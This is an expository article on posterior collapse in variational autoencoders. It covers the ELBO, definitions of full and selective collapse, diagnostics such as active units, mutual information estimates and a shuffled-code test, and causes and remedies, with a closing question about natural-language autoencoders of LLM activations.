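# Posterior collapse: why strong decoders ignore their codes, and whether the remedies work for autoencoders that explain in words

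## Autoencoders, codes and decoders

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks that learn together to compress data and restore it. The encoder turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into a code, usually a vector of tens or hundreds of numbers. The decoder rebuilds the input from the code. People often want the code itself. If a decoder can restore a sentence from 32 numbers, those numbers hold most of the sentence's content, and other programs can use them to search, sort or edit text. Posterior collapse is a training failure in which the decoder learns to produce plausible data but the code carries no information about the input.

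Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) ran into the problem with text in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*. They trained an autoencoder on about 80 million sentences from e-books, mostly fiction, and then fed random codes to the decoder alone. They took the decoder's most probable word at every step, so any variety in the output had to come from the codes. The codes hardly mattered in the basic version of the model. The two samples they print from it, "no," he said and "thank you," he said, are both fluent and very typical of a novel.

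### The variational autoencoder

The model in that experiment was a variational autoencoder, and the formal account of collapse depends on how variational autoencoders differ from plain ones. A plain autoencoder assigns each input one point in the space of codes, and training does nothing to make the points in between meaningful. Bowman and colleagues moved in a straight line from the code for a sentence about buying groceries to the code for one about horses, and halfway along, a plain autoencoder produced "horses are to buy any groceries". A plain autoencoder also offers no way to generate new sentences, because nothing specifies which codes are likely.

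Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which adds a prior: a probability distribution over codes, written $p(z)$, that does not depend on the input. It is nearly always a standard Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. The encoder changes too. For an input $x$ it outputs a distribution over codes, $q(z|x)$, in the form of a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each dimension $i$. The code that reaches the decoder is a random draw from that distribution,

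$$z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $\epsilon_i$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise. When $\sigma_i$ is small, the decoder receives $\mu_i$ almost exactly. When $\mu_i = 0$ and $\sigma_i = 1$ for every input, it receives noise and nothing else.

The decoder defines $p(x|z)$, the probability of the data given a code. Training should make the real data probable under the whole model, which means raising $p(x) = \int p(x|z)\,p(z)\,dz$. That integral runs over every possible code and is out of reach for a neural network decoder. Kingma and Welling therefore maximise a quantity that can never exceed $\log p(x)$, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

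$$\log p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term on the right measures reconstruction. It is the average log probability that the decoder gives to $x$ when it has a code drawn from the encoder's distribution for $x$. For a sentence, this log probability is a sum over the words. For a decoder with Gaussian output, it amounts to the negative squared error plus a constant, as the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) shows.

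The second term is the KL term. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero only when the two are the same. For the Gaussian case each dimension contributes

$$\mathrm{KL}_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \log \sigma_i^2 - 1\big).$$

A dimension with $\mu_i = 1$ and $\sigma_i = 0.5$ thus adds about 0.82 nats, or 1.2 bits, to the KL term (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). A dimension that matches the prior adds nothing.

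Bowman and colleagues point out that with the reconstruction term alone, the encoder would shrink its standard deviations to almost nothing and the VAE would turn back into a plain autoencoder. The KL term penalises small standard deviations, so a dimension stays informative only if it improves reconstruction by more than it adds to the KL term.

Researchers also call the average KL term the rate, because it limits how much the code can carry. He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, use a decomposition that makes the limit explicit:

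$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))\big] = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $I(x;z)$ is the mutual information between input and code, and $q(z)$ is the encoder's distribution averaged over the dataset. Neither part can be negative, so a rate of zero means that the code contains no information about the input. A high rate is weaker evidence that the code is informative, since some of it may come from a mismatch between $q(z)$ and the prior.

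### Decoders that have the earlier words in view

How much a decoder needs the code depends on what other information it has. The early image VAEs used decoders that predict each pixel independently, given the code. The code therefore has to carry all the information about how the parts of a picture fit together, and a decoder that ignored it would predict the pixels poorly.

Text decoders work differently. An autoregressive decoder produces a sequence one piece at a time and bases each prediction on the pieces before it. Long, Cao and Cheung (2019), in *On Posterior Collapse and Encoder Feature Dispersion in Sequence VAEs*, set the two relevant factorisations side by side. An ordinary language model computes

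$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

and the decoder of a text VAE computes the same product with the code as one more input:

$$p(x|z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, z).$$

Without $z$, the second line is a complete, working language model. Image decoders can have this structure too, and the usual example is PixelCNN, a network that predicts an image pixel by pixel.

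Training with teacher forcing makes the code even easier to do without. The decoder is given the true earlier words when it predicts each word, even where it would have written different ones. In the sentence "i went to the kitchen", the decoder already has "i went to the" when it predicts the last word, and grammar and common usage narrow the choice to a modest list of places. The code can help only with choosing from that list, for example "kitchen" over "store". The code could help more with the early words, which are harder to guess, but most words in a long text have plenty of true text before them. The decoder has to continue from its own words only when the finished model generates text.

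*Mutual Information Constraints for Monte-Carlo Objectives to Prevent Posterior Collapse* (Melis, György and Blunsom, 2020) describes what happens to the ELBO in the extreme case where the decoder can model the data without the code, so that $p(x|z) = p(x)$ for every $z$. The reconstruction term then equals $\log p(x)$ whatever the encoder does. The encoder affects only the KL term, which reaches its minimum of zero when the encoder outputs the prior for every input. The bound then equals $\log p(x)$ exactly, so the objective does not penalize ignoring the code. Real decoders fall short of this extreme, so it does not explain why training so often drops a code that would still have helped.

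### What counts as collapse

Full posterior collapse is the state in which

$$q(z|x) = p(z) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

In posterior collapse, the KL term is zero and the code is statistically independent of the data. Bowman and colleagues found that straightforward versions of their text VAE collapsed this way in most training runs with most settings.

The definition of posterior collapse depends on which distribution "posterior" refers to. One candidate is $q(z|x)$, the encoder's approximation. The other is the true posterior, $p(z|x)$, which is the distribution over codes that the prior and the decoder jointly imply by Bayes' rule. He and colleagues require both to equal the prior. They call it inference collapse when the encoder's distribution matches the prior, and model collapse when the true posterior does. During training, inference collapse can occur without model collapse,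 in which case the decoder has begun to depend on the code while the encoder still outputs only noise.

*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) defines collapse in terms of the true posterior alone and proves that it occurs if and only if the latent variable is non-identifiable, meaning that the data are equally probable under every value of the code. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to the prior times $p(x|z)$, so it equals the prior exactly when $p(x|z)$ does not vary with $z$. "The decoder ignores the code" and "the true posterior equals the prior" are therefore equivalent. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (2026) prefers the term "latent variable collapse" to "posterior collapse", arguing that the model loses all information about where an input belongs in the space of codes.

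Exact equality across the whole code is the limiting case. More often some dimensions collapse and others stay in use, and for this researchers need a definition that works one dimension at a time and tolerates small deviations. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, supplied one after remarking that the field had neither measured nor defined collapse consistently. Dimension $i$ has $(\epsilon, \delta)$-collapsed if

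$$\Pr_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q(z_i|x)\,\|\,p(z_i)) < \epsilon\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.01$, a dimension counts as collapsed if its posterior is within 0.01 nats of the prior for at least 99 percent of inputs. By that measure, about 27 percent of the 200 dimensions had collapsed in a VAE trained on images of handwritten digits with the decoder's noise variance fixed at 1, as in many public implementations.

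In *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026) use "posterior collapse" only for total collapse and call partial collapse "selective". A model with selective collapse is in the "polarised regime". Its active dimensions carry information, its passive dimensions have collapsed, and its mixed dimensions are active for some inputs and passive for others.

Selective collapse is not always a fault. A designer who provides 200 dimensions for data that vary in 50 ways should expect many to go unused. Collapse is a problem when the lost dimensions would have held something worth keeping, which a count of collapsed dimensions cannot show. Collapsed dimensions can also still carry information, because practical definitions require the posterior to be only nearly equal to the prior. Clapham and colleagues rescaled the tiny remaining variation in passive dimensions and could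 still recover properties of the input, including its class label. Below, "posterior collapse" without a qualifier means full collapse.

### Good scores with a useless code

Collapse is hard to notice in text models because it barely changes the figures that researchers usually report. Long and colleagues compared a standard text VAE with an ordinary language model on Yahoo texts averaging 79 words. They measured negative log-likelihood, the number of nats a model needs to account for a text, where lower is better. The language model scored 328.0 and the VAE 328.6. The VAE's KL term and estimated mutual information were both 0.0, and none of its 32 code dimensions was active. On Yelp reviews, both models scored 358.1, and the VAE had one active dimension.

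In the same comparison, a training scheme from He and colleagues brought 15 of the code's 32 dimensions into use, but it lowered the Yahoo score only to 326.7, an improvement of about 0.6 percent. Anyone choosing between these models on likelihood alone would have little reason to suspect that one of the codes was empty.

The same thing still happens with images. Demisse (2026), in *λ-VAE*, trained two VAEs with PixelCNN decoders and teacher forcing on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. One was a standard VAE and the other used a modified sampling step meant to prevent collapse. The standard model scored 3.518 bits per dimension and the modified one 3.494 (lower is better), but 378 of the standard model's 512 code dimensions had collapsed, compared with none of the modified model's. The scores may not be strictly comparable, because the modified model samples its codes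 with less noise than its KL term assumes, which probably makes its score look better than it should. The evidence of collapse does not depend on that comparison. When Demisse had the decoders rebuild images without access to the true pixels, the standard model's reconstructions lost details of the input that the modified model's kept.

How much collapse matters depends on what the model is for. A fully collapsed text VAE is in effect a language model, so it still works almost as well for generating text or assigning probabilities to it. But its code no longer represents the sentence or provides a way to steer what the decoder writes, which is what the VAE was supposed to add.

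A code can also be text instead of a vector. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or part of a word). No one can read these numbers directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use English text as the code for activations. One language model writes a text about an activation, and a second rebuilds the activation from that text alone. People are meant to learn from the text what the model is computing, so a partly unused code could mislead them. The training objective measures only how accurately the activation is rebuilt and does not require the text to be readable or relevant. Can such a text end up like the dialogue lines from Bowman's decoder, fluent whatever the activation is? And do the remedies developed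 for vectors still help when the code is made of words?

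## Checking whether the decoder uses the code

Most common measures of collapse are computed only from the encoder. They take little compute and detect the usual case, but an encoder can put information into a code that the decoder never uses. It makes sense to start with the number that training already produces and finish by testing the decoder itself.

### The KL term

If the KL term is close to zero on held-out data, the code gives the decoder almost no information about the input, because this term, the rate, is an upper bound on the information in the code. The total doesn't show how the KL is spread across dimensions. Three nats may come from one useful dimension or from thirty nearly empty ones, so it helps to report the value for each dimension too.

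A high KL term is much less conclusive, because it includes both the mutual information and the mismatch between the prior and $q(z)$, the encoder's average distribution, which contains no information about individual inputs. For example, if an encoder gives one dimension a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for every input, that dimension adds 4.5 nats to the KL term and nothing to the mutual information.

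Real models show the same effect less neatly. He and colleagues trained a text VAE on Yelp reviews, gradually raising the weight on its KL term from a small value. Early in training the KL term grew but the mutual information stayed small, and the model eventually collapsed. They also trained image VAEs on OMNIGLOT, a collection of about 32,000 handwritten characters, with the KL term multiplied by a constant weight below 1. With a weight of 0.8 the KL term was 10.0 nats, and with a weight of 0.2 it was 69.6. A code can at most identify which of the 32,000 images it came from, which takes $\log 32{,}000$, or 10.4 nats, of information. At least 59 of the 69.6 nats were therefore mismatch with the prior rather than information about the images.

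### Active units

Many papers also report a count of active units, a criterion that He and colleagues take from Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov's work on importance weighted autoencoders. For each dimension, one collects the encoder's mean $\mu_i(x)$ for every input and computes the variance of those means across the dataset. The dimension is active if

$$\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mu_i(x)\big) > 0.01.$$

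A dimension whose mean is 3 for every input correctly fails this test, but a dimension can pass while carrying very little information. With a variance of 0.01, the means typically differ from their average by about 0.1, while the noise the encoder adds may have a standard deviation near 1. Such a dimension carries at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 1.01$, about 0.005 nats. In He and colleagues' Yelp runs with a KL weight of 0.6, the code had 3.8 active units on average and a KL term of only 0.2 nats.

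Zhang (2020), in *Understanding the Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders*, tested whether active dimensions matter to the decoder. The criterion for active dimensions ignores the encoder's standard deviations, so Zhang proposed counting "signal dimensions", where the standard deviation is clearly different from 1 for at least some sentences. In VAEs with 64-dimensional codes, trained on sentences from children's books with a target KL term of 50 nats, an average of 44 dimensions were active but only 22 were signal dimensions. Masking everything except the signal dimensions left the reconstruction loss at 34.85 nats. BLEU-2, which measures the overlap between the rebuilt and original sentences, fell from 28.0 to 27.5. About half of the active dimensions therefore contributed almost nothing to reconstruction.

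Zhang also masked single dimensions in a model with a target of 15 nats, which had 11 active units and 7 signal dimensions. Masking any of the four active units that were not signal dimensions left all three sample reconstructions unchanged. Masking a signal dimension could change the whole sentence, as when "i do n t want any good" became "did you ever really think so?" Three sentences are a small sample, but the result agrees with the figures for the full test set.

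The threshold can also miss informative dimensions. If a dimension's means vary by less than 0.1 but its noise is much smaller still, it counts as inactive even though it is informative. Its KL term will be large, which is one reason to keep both numbers. Counts of collapsed dimensions, such as Demisse's for the λ-VAE, also describe only what the encoder does.

### Mutual information estimates

The KL term includes the mismatch between $q(z)$ and the prior, which a direct estimate of $I(x;z)$ leaves out. The usual estimate is the mean of $\log q(z|x) - \log q(z)$ over codes drawn one per input, with $q(z)$ approximated by averaging the encoder's distributions over a set of $N$ inputs.

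Approximating $q(z)$ introduces errors. He et al. describe their estimator as biased because it targets an upper bound on the mutual information. If the $N$ inputs used to approximate $q(z)$ include the one that produced the code, the average over them is at least $q(z|x)/N$, so the estimate cannot exceed about $\log N$, however informative the code is. On OMNIGLOT, the estimates stayed between 3.84 and 3.93 nats while the KL term ran from 10 to 70. The estimator may have caused this plateau, since batches of 50 would limit the estimates to about $\log 50$, or 3.91 nats. When estimates level off, repeating them with a larger $N$ can help show whether the code has stopped gaining information or the estimator has reached its limit.

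A correct estimate still leaves the decoder out. It measures how much the encoder puts into the code, and it would be just as high if the decoder multiplied every code by zero. Melis and colleagues therefore estimate the information from the true posterior $p(z|x)$, which depends on the decoder. They draw $m$ codes $z_1, \dots, z_m$ from the encoder and give each the weight $w_j = p(x|z_j)\,p(z_j)/q(z_j|x)$. Then

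$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \approx \frac{\sum_j w_j \log p(x|z_j)}{\sum_j w_j} - \log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_j w_j\Big).$$

If the decoder ignores the code, $p(x|z_j)$ is the same for every $j$, and the two terms cancel as $m$ grows. With a single sample, the formula reduces to an estimate of the ordinary KL term, so the gain comes entirely from using many samples. This correction is most needed in models trained with objectives that also use several samples per input. Melis and colleagues found that the encoder's KL term in such models could "wildly under- or overestimate" the information in the model. When the encoder's distribution is much narrower than the true posterior, the weights become erratic and $m$ has to be very large.

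Hayashi (2026), in *Lost and Found in Translation*, describes a further limit of usage counts, entropies and mutual information. Even together, they cannot distinguish a decoder that agrees with the encoder from one that consistently mismatches its regions. Suppose we divide the space of codes into $K$ regions and give each sampled code two labels, one for the region where the encoder placed it and one for the prototype that the decoder's output most resembles. A table of the two labels shows how the decoder treats each region. If the decoder's output resembles prototype 2 for region 1, prototype 3 for region 2 and so on, with prototype 1 for region $K$, the labels never agree. Yet every region is in use, and the mutual information between the labels is $\log K$, as it would be with perfect agreement.

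A decoder that mixed up its codes so thoroughly would also reconstruct badly, and training would probably correct it. In one of Hayashi's small models, agreement rose from 24.5 percent at epoch 1,000 to 98 percent at epoch 200,000. A strong decoder is more likely to have another fault from Hayashi's list, treating several of the encoder's regions as one. The encoder then still scores well on every measure above.

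### The shuffled-code test

*Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* equates collapse with a likelihood $p(x|z)$ that is the same for every code, and one can test that directly by changing the code. The shuffled-code test takes a batch of held-out inputs, draws a code for each, and computes the reconstruction loss twice, once with the right codes and once after handing every input the code of another. The gap is

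$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log p(x_i|z_i) - \log p(x_i|z_{\pi(i)})\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is a random reordering that leaves no input with its own code. An autoregressive decoder should see the same true earlier words both times, so that the code is the only difference.

If $G$ is zero up to sampling error, the decoder makes no measurable use of the differences between codes. An advantage of shuffling codes over replacing them with zeros or random noise is that the decoder still receives the kind of codes it was trained on, so a higher loss does not merely reflect unfamiliar input. Shuffling also works on one dimension at a time, or on texts instead of vectors.

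A positive gap can overstate how much the code helps. Suppose the decoder gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.5 with the right code and 0.05 with a wrong one, and a decoder trained without any code would give it 0.2. The gap is $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, but the code improves the prediction by only $\log 2.5$, or 0.9 nats. The rest arises because the wrong code makes the prediction worse than it would be with no code. For this reason, $G$ exceeds the mutual information even for a decoder that uses its codes perfectly. A plain language model of the same size provides the missing baseline. In He and colleagues' runs on Yahoo texts with a KL weight of 0.2, the reconstruction loss works out at 316.8 nats, against 328.0 for the language model. The code therefore reduced the loss by 11.2 nats, but the KL term was larger, at 19.1 nats.

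The test also shows little about what information the decoder takes from the code. Zhang found that text VAEs tend to encode the first few words of a sentence, and a code containing only those words would still produce a clear gap. Splitting $G$ by word position would reveal this, as would shuffling only among inputs that share an obvious feature, such as length, topic or opening words. If the gap disappears within such groups, the code holds little beyond that feature.

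### When the measures disagree

The figures below are invented, for five text VAEs with 32-dimensional codes. All values except the counts are in nats per text.

| Model | KL term | Mutual information | Active units | Shuffled-code gap | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | Full collapse |
| B | 9.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 | Empty code, despite the high KL term |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.3 | Almost collapsed, despite the active units |
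| D | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10 | 0.0 | Informative code that the decoder ignores |
| E | 6.0 | 4.0 | 10 | 7.0 | Code in use |

Model B could arise if the encoder gave two dimensions a mean of 3 for every text, which adds 4.5 nats to the KL divergence for each dimension. In model C, five dimensions exceed the activity threshold but together hold less than a third of a bit of information.

Models D and E match on every measure taken at the encoder, and only shuffling the codes distinguishes them. Someone who saw only the first three measures would think D had succeeded. Training on the ELBO would not normally keep a model in D's condition for long, because a KL term of 6 nats lowers the ELBO and here brings no better reconstruction. One would expect such a model early in training, or under an objective that stops the KL term from falling. The sensible next step is to find out why the decoder doesn't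 use $z$, since putting more information into the code would not help.

### When the right amount of information is known

None of these measures shows how much information the code should carry. Nobody knows that amount for ordinary text, but in a game with dice or cards the rules determine it. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) uses this fact to check a world model, a network that learns the rules of a game from play so that other networks can train inside it. At each step, an encoder that receives the new observation produces a code, and a second network predicts the code's distribution from the history alone. This predicted distribution is the prior.

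Now suppose that one of $K$ equally likely outcomes is picked at random. If the prior equals the average of the encoder's distributions, the mismatch part of the KL term is zero, leaving only the mutual information between code and outcome. This is the uncertainty about the outcome before seeing the code, $\log K$, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A model that can reconstruct every outcome exactly has no uncertainty left, so its average KL term should be $\log K$. For a die, this is $\log 6$, or 1.79 nats. A lower value means the code fails to separate some outcomes.

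Holeček and Lisý ran the check on Leduc poker, which has six cards. Two players receive one private card each, so there are 30 possible deals and the target is ln 30, or 3.40 nats. With the standard loss weights of DreamerV3, the single-player system that NashDreamer builds on, the KL term at the deal settled near 1.5 nats, enough to tell apart four or five equally likely deals. Smaller weights on the KL losses raised it to 2.9 nats.

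Values above the target can also reveal a problem. Later in the game one of the four remaining cards is turned up, and the target is $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats. In a variant that did not pull the encoder towards the prior, the value reached 2.4 nats. The prior had spread over many codes that matched no real card, and the excess came from this mismatch, which also inflates the KL term in an ordinary VAE.

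Mismatch can raise the KL term to its target even when information is missing, so hitting the target doesn't prove that the model is good. With the standard weights, the KL term was about 1.45 at the turned-up card, close to the ideal, but across all chance events in the game, about 43 percent of the prior's probability fell on codes that decoded to no real outcome. A low KL term can also be less harmful than it looks. One variant scored about 1.5 at the deal because it settled the first player's card at one step and the second player's at the next, and this did surprisingly little harm to the strategies trained inside it.

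### Which check to run when

1. Look at the KL term on held-out data. If it is near zero, the code has collapsed and no further test is necessary.
2. If it is well above zero, estimate the mutual information, with $\log N$ comfortably larger than the KL term. An estimate near zero means an empty code.
3. Use active units and the KL term of each dimension to choose dimensions for closer study. Neither shows that the decoder uses them.
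4. Shuffle the codes. With no gap, look for the fault in the decoder. With a clear gap, shuffle again among similar inputs and compare the reconstruction loss with that of a model that has no code.
5. Where the data contain a chance event with $K$ equally likely outcomes, compare the KL term there with $\log K$, and decode the codes to see whether they match real outcomes.

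## Finding out why the decoder ignores the code

When the checks show that a decoder ignores its code, the remedy depends on the cause. The training objective may not reward using the code. Training may go wrong early, before the encoder and decoder have learned a shared meaning for the codes. Or the model's settings may mean that the best available fit to the data leaves the code unused. *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network* (Kinoshita, Oono and colleagues, 2023) sorts the literature similarly, by whether papers attribute collapse to variational inference, the optimisation procedure or the formulation of the model. The causes can occur together, but they produce different symptoms.

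### An objective that gives the code no advantage

Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016), in *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, treat the ELBO as the length of a message. Under an ideal coding scheme, something with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to transmit, so better predictions make shorter messages. Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the trained VAE, and the sender wants to transmit $x$:

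1. The sender draws a code $z$ from $q(z|x)$ and transmits it, which costs $-\log p(z)$.
2. The sender transmits $x$ with the help of the decoder, which costs $-\log p(x|z)$.
3. The receiver, who now has $x$, runs the same encoder and works out which random choice the sender made in step 1. That choice can carry a second, unrelated message, so its length comes off the total.

This scheme is called bits-back coding, and its expected length is exactly the negative ELBO. By Bayes' rule, the length can also be written as

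$$-\mathrm{ELBO} = -\log p(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\big).$$

The first part is the length needed to encode $x$ under the model as a whole. The second is the extra length caused by any mismatch between the encoder and the true posterior. Using the code shortens the message only if it reduces the first part by more than it increases the second.

A made-up dataset shows when that happens. Each text is ten tokens long, either all As or all Bs with equal probability, so it contains one bit of information. The code is a single bit whose two values are equally likely under the prior. The table gives the KL term plus the reconstruction loss, in bits.

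| Decoder | Code unused | Code names the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Sees earlier tokens | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Predicts each token alone | 0 + 10 = 10 | 1 + 0 = 1 |

Suppose a fair coin flip picks one of two tokens, and the text repeats that token ten times. A decoder that sees earlier tokens needs one bit for the first token and none for the nine repeats. The code can save that one bit, but it adds one bit to the KL term, so there is no net saving. A decoder that predicts each token independently needs ten bits without the code, so the code saves nine bits overall.

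The tie in the first row holds only when the encoder matches the true posterior. Suppose the decoder treats the code as right 90 percent of the time, but the encoder outputs the right letter only 80 percent of the time. The KL term is then 0.278 bits and the reconstruction term 0.786 bits, for a total of 1.064. If the encoder were also right 90 percent of the time, the total would be exactly 1 bit, so the extra 0.064 bits come from the mismatch, not from noise itself. An unused code avoids these extra bits because the true posterior is then the prior, which the encoder can match exactly. For the decoder that predicts each token alone, the mismatch would have to add more than nine bits before dropping the code lowered the total.

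Real encoders nearly always have some mismatch, because they output simple Gaussians and the true posterior usually has a more complicated shape. Chen and colleagues therefore conclude that with a sufficiently powerful decoder, most practical VAEs should ignore the code even if optimisation is perfect. In general, whatever the decoder can model without the code stays out of the code, a tendency they call information preference. It affects weak decoders too. For example, if each text had an eleventh token, chosen by a separate coin flip, the decoder that predicts each token alone would need one bit for it with or without the code. *Auxiliary Guided Autoregressive Variational Autoencoders* (2017) concludes from this tendency that, for a given encoder, an autoregressive decoder uses the code only if the decoder's capacity is sufficiently restricted.

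Melis and colleagues prove that a collapsed model can match the data distribution perfectly if and only if the data satisfy the independence assumptions built into the decoder. An autoregressive decoder that conditions on all earlier tokens makes no such assumptions, so a perfect collapsed model always exists in principle. A decoder that predicts each pixel separately can't match real images without the code, because their pixels are not independent. In a conditional VAE, a second input can stand in for the code, much as the earlier tokens do in an autoregressive decoder.

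The typical sign of this cause is an empty code and a likelihood as good as that of a model without a code, as in the Yahoo comparison above (328.6 nats against 328.0). *The Usual Suspects?* (Dai, Wang and Wipf, 2019) uses good likelihoods to distinguish this kind of collapse from collapse caused by a badly set noise level, which can also worsen the likelihood. The sign is not conclusive, because faulty training of a strong decoder can produce the same figures. A better test is to take a model whose code is in use and continue training it on the plain ELBO. If the objective favours an empty code, the KL term should gradually fall to zero.

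### An encoder that lags behind the decoder

He and colleagues start from the same rewritten ELBO, $\log p(x) - \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x))$, and ask how each network changes it. The encoder affects only the second term, so it can raise the ELBO only by matching the true posterior more closely. The decoder affects both terms, so it can raise the ELBO either by modelling the data better or by moving the true posterior towards the encoder's current output.

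At the start of training, the encoder's distribution and the true posterior are both close to the prior. When the decoder begins to use the code, the true posterior moves away from the prior, and the mismatch between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior grows until the encoder catches up. If the encoder is slow, the decoder can remove the mismatch by ignoring the code again. He et al. argue that training then settles in a local optimum, where no small step improves the model even if a much better model that uses the code exists.

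To watch this happen, they generated 20,000 ten-token sequences from a small recurrent network with a known two-dimensional code and trained a VAE with a one-dimensional code on most of them. For 500 held-out sequences, they plotted the mean of the true posterior on the horizontal axis and the encoder's mean on the vertical axis. A well-trained encoder would put the points on the diagonal. All the points began at the origin and then spread out horizontally, which means that the decoder had begun to link codes to data while the encoder still gave every sequence nearly the same mean. By the end, the points had returned to the origin.

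As a remedy, He and colleagues propose aggressive encoder training, in which they update the encoder repeatedly before each decoder update until the ELBO stops improving, usually after 30 to 100 steps. After each pass through the data, they estimate the mutual information on held-out inputs. When it stops rising, usually within five passes, they return to ordinary training. With this method, the points for the synthetic data moved to the diagonal and stayed near it.

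On real data, they compared the method with standard training and with an autoregressive model that has no code. The table gives means over five runs, in nats.

| Data | Loss, no code | Loss, standard VAE | Loss, aggressive training | KL term, standard | KL term, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo | 328.0 | 329.0 | 328.2 | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| Yelp | 358.1 | 358.3 | 356.9 | 0.0 | 3.4 |
| OMNIGLOT | 89.73 | 89.41 | 89.05 | 1.51 | 2.51 |

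Both VAEs used the same networks and objective, so neither the networks nor the objective made collapse unavoidable. The code also stayed in use during the ordinary training that followed the aggressive phase, which would not be expected if the ELBO were clearly higher with an empty code. In single runs on Yelp, the KL term was 1.1 nats with 10 encoder steps per decoder update and 3.6 nats with 30. The aggressive phase increased training time by a factor of 2.2 to 3.7.

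However, the likelihood improved only slightly. On Yahoo, a VAE with 5.6 nats in its code modelled the text no better than a language model without a code, much as the two tied in the ten-token example. The better Yahoo score of 326.7 mentioned earlier came from combining aggressive training with a gradually rising KL weight.

One can test whether the encoder is lagging by pausing early in training, freezing the decoder and training only the encoder. If the encoder was lagging, the ELBO and the KL term should both rise. If the decoder ignores the code, the encoder can improve the ELBO only by moving closer to the prior, which lowers the KL term. The test has to come early because the encoder no longer lags after full collapse.

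Other features of training also encourage collapse. Melis and colleagues point out that drawing random codes adds noise to the gradients, which a model can remove by ignoring the codes. They also describe a feedback loop in which a poor encoder makes the gradients noisier, and the noise makes the encoder harder to train. Demisse argues that the split between active and collapsed dimensions is both an early sign of further collapse and a cause of it.

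### A decoder with too much noise

Collapse can also occur with a very weak decoder and an encoder that is exactly right. Lucas and colleagues show this for a linear VAE, whose decoder multiplies the code by a matrix and adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. This model is called probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA), and its best solution has a simple formula.

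PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most. Take one such direction, in which the data have variance $\lambda$, and a code dimension that the decoder multiplies by $w$ along it. The model then gives the data a variance of $w^2 + \sigma^2$ in that direction. The best fit makes this equal to the real variance, so

$$w^2 = \lambda - \sigma^2 \quad \text{if } \lambda > \sigma^2, \qquad w = 0 \quad \text{otherwise.}$$

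If the noise alone accounts for all the variance in a direction, the code has nothing to add there and the dimension collapses. For a dimension that survives, the encoder's standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{\lambda}$, and substituting this into the Gaussian KL formula gives an average KL of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(\lambda/\sigma^2)$.

Suppose the data have variances of 4, 1.5 and 0.5 in three directions, and the code has three dimensions. The KL terms, in nats, are:

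| Variance of the data | Noise variance 1 | Noise variance 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| 1.5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the noise removes the second dimension and halves the information in the first. At a noise variance of 4 or more, the whole code collapses.

A model can also learn its noise variance. The best value is then the average variance in the directions the code leaves out. In this example, a two-dimensional code gives a value of 0.5 and keeps the directions with variances 4 and 1.5. If the noise is instead fixed too high, training can get stuck at a stable maximum where a dimension has collapsed. Learning the noise makes training easier because it turns that point into a saddle, which training can escape by reducing the noise and then encoding the missing direction.

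Lucas and colleagues tested how far this carries over to deep networks, using handwritten digits and a 200-dimensional code. About 90 percent of the dimensions collapsed with the noise variance fixed at 10, 3 percent at 0.1, and none at 0.01. But the average ELBO was much worse with a noise variance of 0.01 (about −38,600) than with 1 (about −1,022). It was still worse after the researchers refitted the noise to the trained networks, at −2,091 compared with −1,018.

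Learning the noise variance helped less than the linear theory suggests. Models that started with a variance of 10 ended with 74 percent of their dimensions collapsed, while models that started at 0.001 ended with 27 percent collapsed. Yet all finished with similar variances, about 1.2 to 1.3. Lucas and colleagues suspect that local optima are part of the reason.

*Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the threshold for full collapse to nonlinear VAEs with Gaussian outputs. Its approximate criterion is that full collapse should occur when the noise variance exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction. In networks with two hidden layers, trained on synthetic data whose largest variance was 1, the KL term fell to zero as the noise variance reached 1.

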